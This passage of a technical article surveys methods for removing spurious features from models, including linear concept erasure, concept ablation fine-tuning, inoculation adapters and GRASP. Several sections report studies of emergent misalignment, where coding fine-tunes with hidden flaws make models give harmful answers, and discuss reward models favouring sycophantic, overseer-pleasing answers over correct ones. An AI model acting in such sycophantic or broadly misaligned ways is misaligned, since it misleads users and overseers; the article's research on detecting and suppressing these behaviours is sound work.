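$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, z) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

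The last term points along the task direction, so erasing the total also erases some of the task information. He and colleagues therefore erase only $c_0$ and $c_1$, which describe how the feature varies among examples with the same label. On the X-rays, this brought the linear classifier back to 0.865. The method clearly outperformed LEACE only where the association was strong. On pairs of attributes in CelebA, most of them weakly associated, the improvement didn't pass the study's statistical test.

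This repair needs counterexamples. In the confounded biographies, gender doesn't vary within a profession, so $c_0$ and $c_1$ are both zero and the repaired method would erase nothing, while LEACE would erase the task information. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) instead requires the erasure to leave the covariance between the activations and the task label unchanged. On fully confounded data, that covariance is the same vector the method has to remove, so no erasure can satisfy both conditions.

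Linear erasure also protects only against linear classifiers. After He and colleagues applied LEACE to CelebA images, linear classifiers could barely detect the erased attributes in new images, with areas under the curve of 0.54 to 0.55, but small nonlinear networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. A developer who reuses an encoder after linear erasure should therefore keep the new head linear. Adding layers or fine-tuning the encoder could recover the feature.

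### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Sometimes a frozen encoder isn't enough, because the developer wants to train the whole language model. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions from the activations while the model trains. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted concept, each activation $h$ becomes

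$$h' = h - UU^\top h.$$

The gradients pass through the same projection, so training can't reduce the loss by changing what the model represents along those directions.

Researchers have applied such methods to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as confounding. Every training example contained insecure code, and the instructions used to generate the examples asked for hidden flaws like those a malicious author would insert. The data therefore gave the model no way to learn the coding task separately from the malicious persona. In an earlier experiment, the same kind of code presented as teaching material did not cause misalignment.

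*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) tested CAFT on nine tasks whose training data showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, the model was trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French, with the aim that it learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. Other tasks paired writing in capitals with hate speech or with sycophancy. On average, CAFT was worse than the best methods at keeping the wanted trait while suppressing the unwanted one. But the results varied a lot between tasks and the confidence intervals were wide, so this doesn't settle which method is better.

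Their own method works in almost the opposite way. They first train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They attach it to the model, keep it fixed during training on the confounded data, and then remove it. Because the adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn it. The separate examples provide the information missing from the confounded data, but they didn't need to resemble that data. Adapters trained on a different source of text suppressed the unwanted trait about as well as adapters trained on the same source, while adapters with random weights did not suppress it.

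Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object to CAFT on two grounds. It requires someone to identify the unwanted concept in advance, and it blocks everything the model represents along the chosen directions, including information that the task may need. Their alternative, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and finds the strongest single pattern in each weight update, described by an output direction $u_1$ and an input direction $v_1$. It then starts again from the original model and removes that pattern from every gradient $g$:

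$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, u_1 v_1^\top \rangle\, u_1 v_1^\top.$$

The model keeps whatever it already represented along these directions, but fine-tuning can't make it rely on them more. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, this eliminated the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance that ordinary fine-tuning gave. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold.

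GRASP needs no labels for the unwanted concept, but the swap argument still applies to it. It assumes that the spurious trait is consistent across the examples and more surprising to the pretrained model than the varied task is. If a developer wanted to teach the model a consistent and surprising persona, the same procedure would remove it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the pattern and deciding whether it is worth removing, which reintroduces human judgement.

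### Finding and judging the feature

All of these methods depend on finding the feature first. The autoencoders in the first biography experiment left 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and nobody can inspect features hidden in that remainder. Someone must also be able to interpret the feature. Marks and colleagues tried to run SHIFT on individual neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

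Even a recognised spurious feature may not be separable from the core feature. Deleting neurons chosen with labelled counterexamples still worked much less well than SHIFT, because the neurons that contributed most to gender predictions were also useful for predicting professions. Image encoders had a similar problem with neurons that responded to both birds and backgrounds. Sparse autoencoders improve the separation but don't guarantee it, as the damage to Gemma's classifier shows.

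The person's judgement strongly affects the result. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) compared two deletions of equal size in a model of clinical text. Blocking features that reflected artifacts improved the model's predictions, while blocking features related to mortality made them worse. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) warns that inaccurate feedback can cancel the benefit of removing concepts. Its method also assumes that a concept is spurious for the whole task, so it doesn't directly handle a concept that is misleading for some classes and useful for others.

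Gender and profession are easy for a person to tell apart. Marks and colleagues also had a harder case in mind, in which a model learns from human ratings and "what the overseer approves of" predicts the ratings as well as "what is actually good". The Alignment Forum post proposes testing SHIFT on reward models, which score an AI system's answers during training, by trying to separate sycophancy from correctness. Its author knew of no such test. With SHIFT, a person has to look at a feature that is active on answers that are both flattering and correct, and decide which of the two properties it represents. Telling a model in a prompt which feature to use also requires a person to distinguish the two properties, but the model finds the feature itself.
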